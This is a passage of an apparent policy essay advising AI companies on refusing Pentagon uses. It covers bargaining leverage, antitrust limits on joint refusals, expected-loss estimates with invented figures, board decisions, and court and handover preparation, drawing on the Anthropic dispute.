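If a company refuses a use because its AI isn't reliable enough, the Pentagon can answer that it regularly tests imperfect weapons and accepts the remaining risk itself. The company should therefore specify what test results would change its mind. Otherwise officials may reasonably suspect that its real objection is moral, not technical.

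### Does it help to publish limits in advance?

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how negotiators can gain by visibly limiting their own options. If a company has promised its staff and customers that it won't support mass surveillance, breaking the promise would hurt the company. A government that knows this may not bother to ask. If the company first mentions the limit during negotiations, it looks more like an opening bid.

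The customer can also make it hard for itself to back down. Hegseth had already ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language, so an exception for Anthropic would have encouraged other suppliers to ask for one. He also wrote publicly that the Pentagon's position "will never waver". By then neither side could give way without embarrassment, even though Michael still thought the drafts were close.

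The courts disagree about what provoked the punishment, and the answer matters to other companies. Lin found that it was Anthropic's public criticism. She thought the record plausibly suggested that officials would have quietly made a deal after punishing the company in public. The D.C. Circuit's majority found that the refusal itself was the reason. If Lin is right, a company can reduce its risk by refusing quietly, but if the majority is right, silence wouldn't have helped Anthropic.

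A cautious company can publish its limits when no deal is pending and word them to apply to every customer. Once talks begin, it can avoid commenting on them while they might still succeed. The drawback is that people can't criticise terms they haven't heard about, and public criticism may have helped OpenAI get better surveillance terms.

### What if a competitor signs?

A supplier's bargaining power depends on what the customer would lose without it. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI's agreement, announced within hours of the punishment, made his claim much more believable.

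Anthropic still had some bargaining power, because replacing Claude on classified networks took more than six months. But Michael has since said that relying on a single model was a mistake and that the Pentagon's priority is to have several, so the next supplier to refuse will probably be easier to replace.

A company that refuses alone may keep itself out of work it considers wrong, but it can't stop the Pentagon from using another model for the same work, and that model may be no more reliable. The company also can't count on everyone else refusing, and the Pentagon needs only one good supplier to accept. Eight companies signed classified-network agreements in May. If each had an 80 percent chance of refusing a bad term, and they decided independently, the chance that all eight would refuse would be 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent.

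If all the companies used the same terms, none could win business by dropping a safeguard, and soldiers would face the same rules whichever model they used. But common terms would also strengthen the government's objection. Officials can buy elsewhere when one company declines. If every capable supplier insisted on the same limit, officials would have no alternative, and private executives would in fact be deciding what the military could do with the technology.

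Competition law makes such an agreement risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and it covers joint refusals to sell to a government. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), a group of lawyers in Washington had agreed to stop representing poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled this illegal, even though the lawyers argued that better pay would improve the defence of the poor. Seeking safeguards rather than money may not protect AI companies, because in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) the court rejected engineers' argument that they had to ban competitive bidding to protect public safety.

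Some approaches are safer:

- Each company can choose and publish its own limits without discussing them with competitors. Similar decisions are generally legal if nobody agreed on them.
- Companies can jointly ask Congress for a law, since competition law generally doesn't apply to lobbying.
- A company can ask the Pentagon to offer everyone the same terms, as OpenAI did, and leave the decision to the customer.
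- Companies can ask the Justice Department for its view of a proposed agreement before they make it, though they would be asking the same government that they want to restrain.

A law is the best of these options because it would bind the government and every supplier, and legislators would be accountable for it. But a law won't pass within a three-day deadline. Until one passes, executives at competing companies shouldn't call each other to ask what terms they would accept.

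### Estimate the cost before the threat arrives

A company can estimate the cost of refusing while nobody is threatening it. For each possible punishment, it multiplies the chance that the government would impose it by the yearly revenue at risk and by the number of years before a court or a settlement would end the punishment. The figures below are invented.

| Punishment | Chance | Yearly revenue at risk | Time until it ends | Expected loss |
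|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon cancels the disputed contract | 100% | $100 million | 12 months | $100 million |
| All agencies stop buying | 50% | $200 million | 6 months | $50 million |
| Contractors have to leave | 30% | $2 billion | 2 months | $100 million |

The expected loss is $250 million. If the contractor boycott lasted a year instead of two months, its expected cost would rise to $600 million and the total expected loss to $750 million. So a lawyer who can shorten the boycott by getting a fast injunction may be worth far more to the company than a better forecast of what officials will do.

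A company that could absorb the average loss might not survive a much larger one. If all three punishments happened and lasted a year, this company would lose $2.3 billion, and its directors need to know whether it would survive that. A company that wouldn't should reduce its dependence on government customers and their contractors before it takes on another large contract.

The estimate should include government powers unrelated to purchasing. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply in time only by disabling the models for all customers, according to Krikorian's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. *AI #173* reports that the administration's stated reason was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Nobody has shown that the order was punishment for February's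 refusal, but it illustrates how quickly the government can interrupt a company's ordinary business.

### What should the board decide?

The directors should approve each red line in a calm period, together with the largest loss they would accept to keep it. If they wouldn't accept any serious loss, the company should call the limit a preference and not publish it as a promise.

When an official makes a threat, the chief executive should tell the directors the same day and bring them an updated estimate. The directors should then vote on whether to keep the limit, because by that point the chief executive may have spent weeks arguing with the officials and could reject a good offer out of anger or accept a bad one out of exhaustion. Directors with ties to a competing supplier shouldn't vote.

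The directors also have to think about later threats. They can reasonably accept a large loss now to discourage those threats, but they may be wrong about how the government will react. Hegseth had other suppliers, and he may have wanted to influence them as much as to change Anthropic's mind.

### Prepare for court and for leaving

Anthropic got its injunction 17 days after it sued. A company that wants to get one as quickly should have outside lawyers ready who know which court hears challenges under each law. Its engineers should already have written down, in plain terms they can swear to in court, what the company can see, change or switch off after delivery. In San Francisco, that evidence defeated the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. The lawyers should also study the Defense Production Act, which the government might use to try to force the company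 to supply its model.

The company's messages will become evidence. Lin relied on the respectful tone of Amodei's emails and his offers to help with a handover. But on 27 February Amodei also sent staff a memo that called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". The memo leaked, and the government later cited it in court. The government also complained that an Anthropic executive, while talking to a contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei said the company had no objection to that use. A company should have one named person ask such questions in writing and explain whether the concern is technical, legal or moral.

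The company's sales team needs a short letter for customers on the first day, explaining what the government's order does and doesn't cover. Hegseth's public order went much further than any law allowed, but a nervous customer may leave before a judge rules on such an order.

Finally, the company should have a handover plan ready that lists every partner that supplies the model. The Pentagon needed more than 180 days to replace Claude in some classified work, so nine months of continued service may be a realistic offer. Engineers can also help test the replacement.

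Wei and Shu suggest judging a military system by whether its mission could continue if one supplier withdrew. A company that wants to be free to refuse should encourage its customer to meet that standard from the start, by keeping a second model ready. The company would give up some bargaining power and perhaps some sales. But officials would have less reason to fear a refusal, and a refusal would be less likely to leave soldiers without a tool they need.
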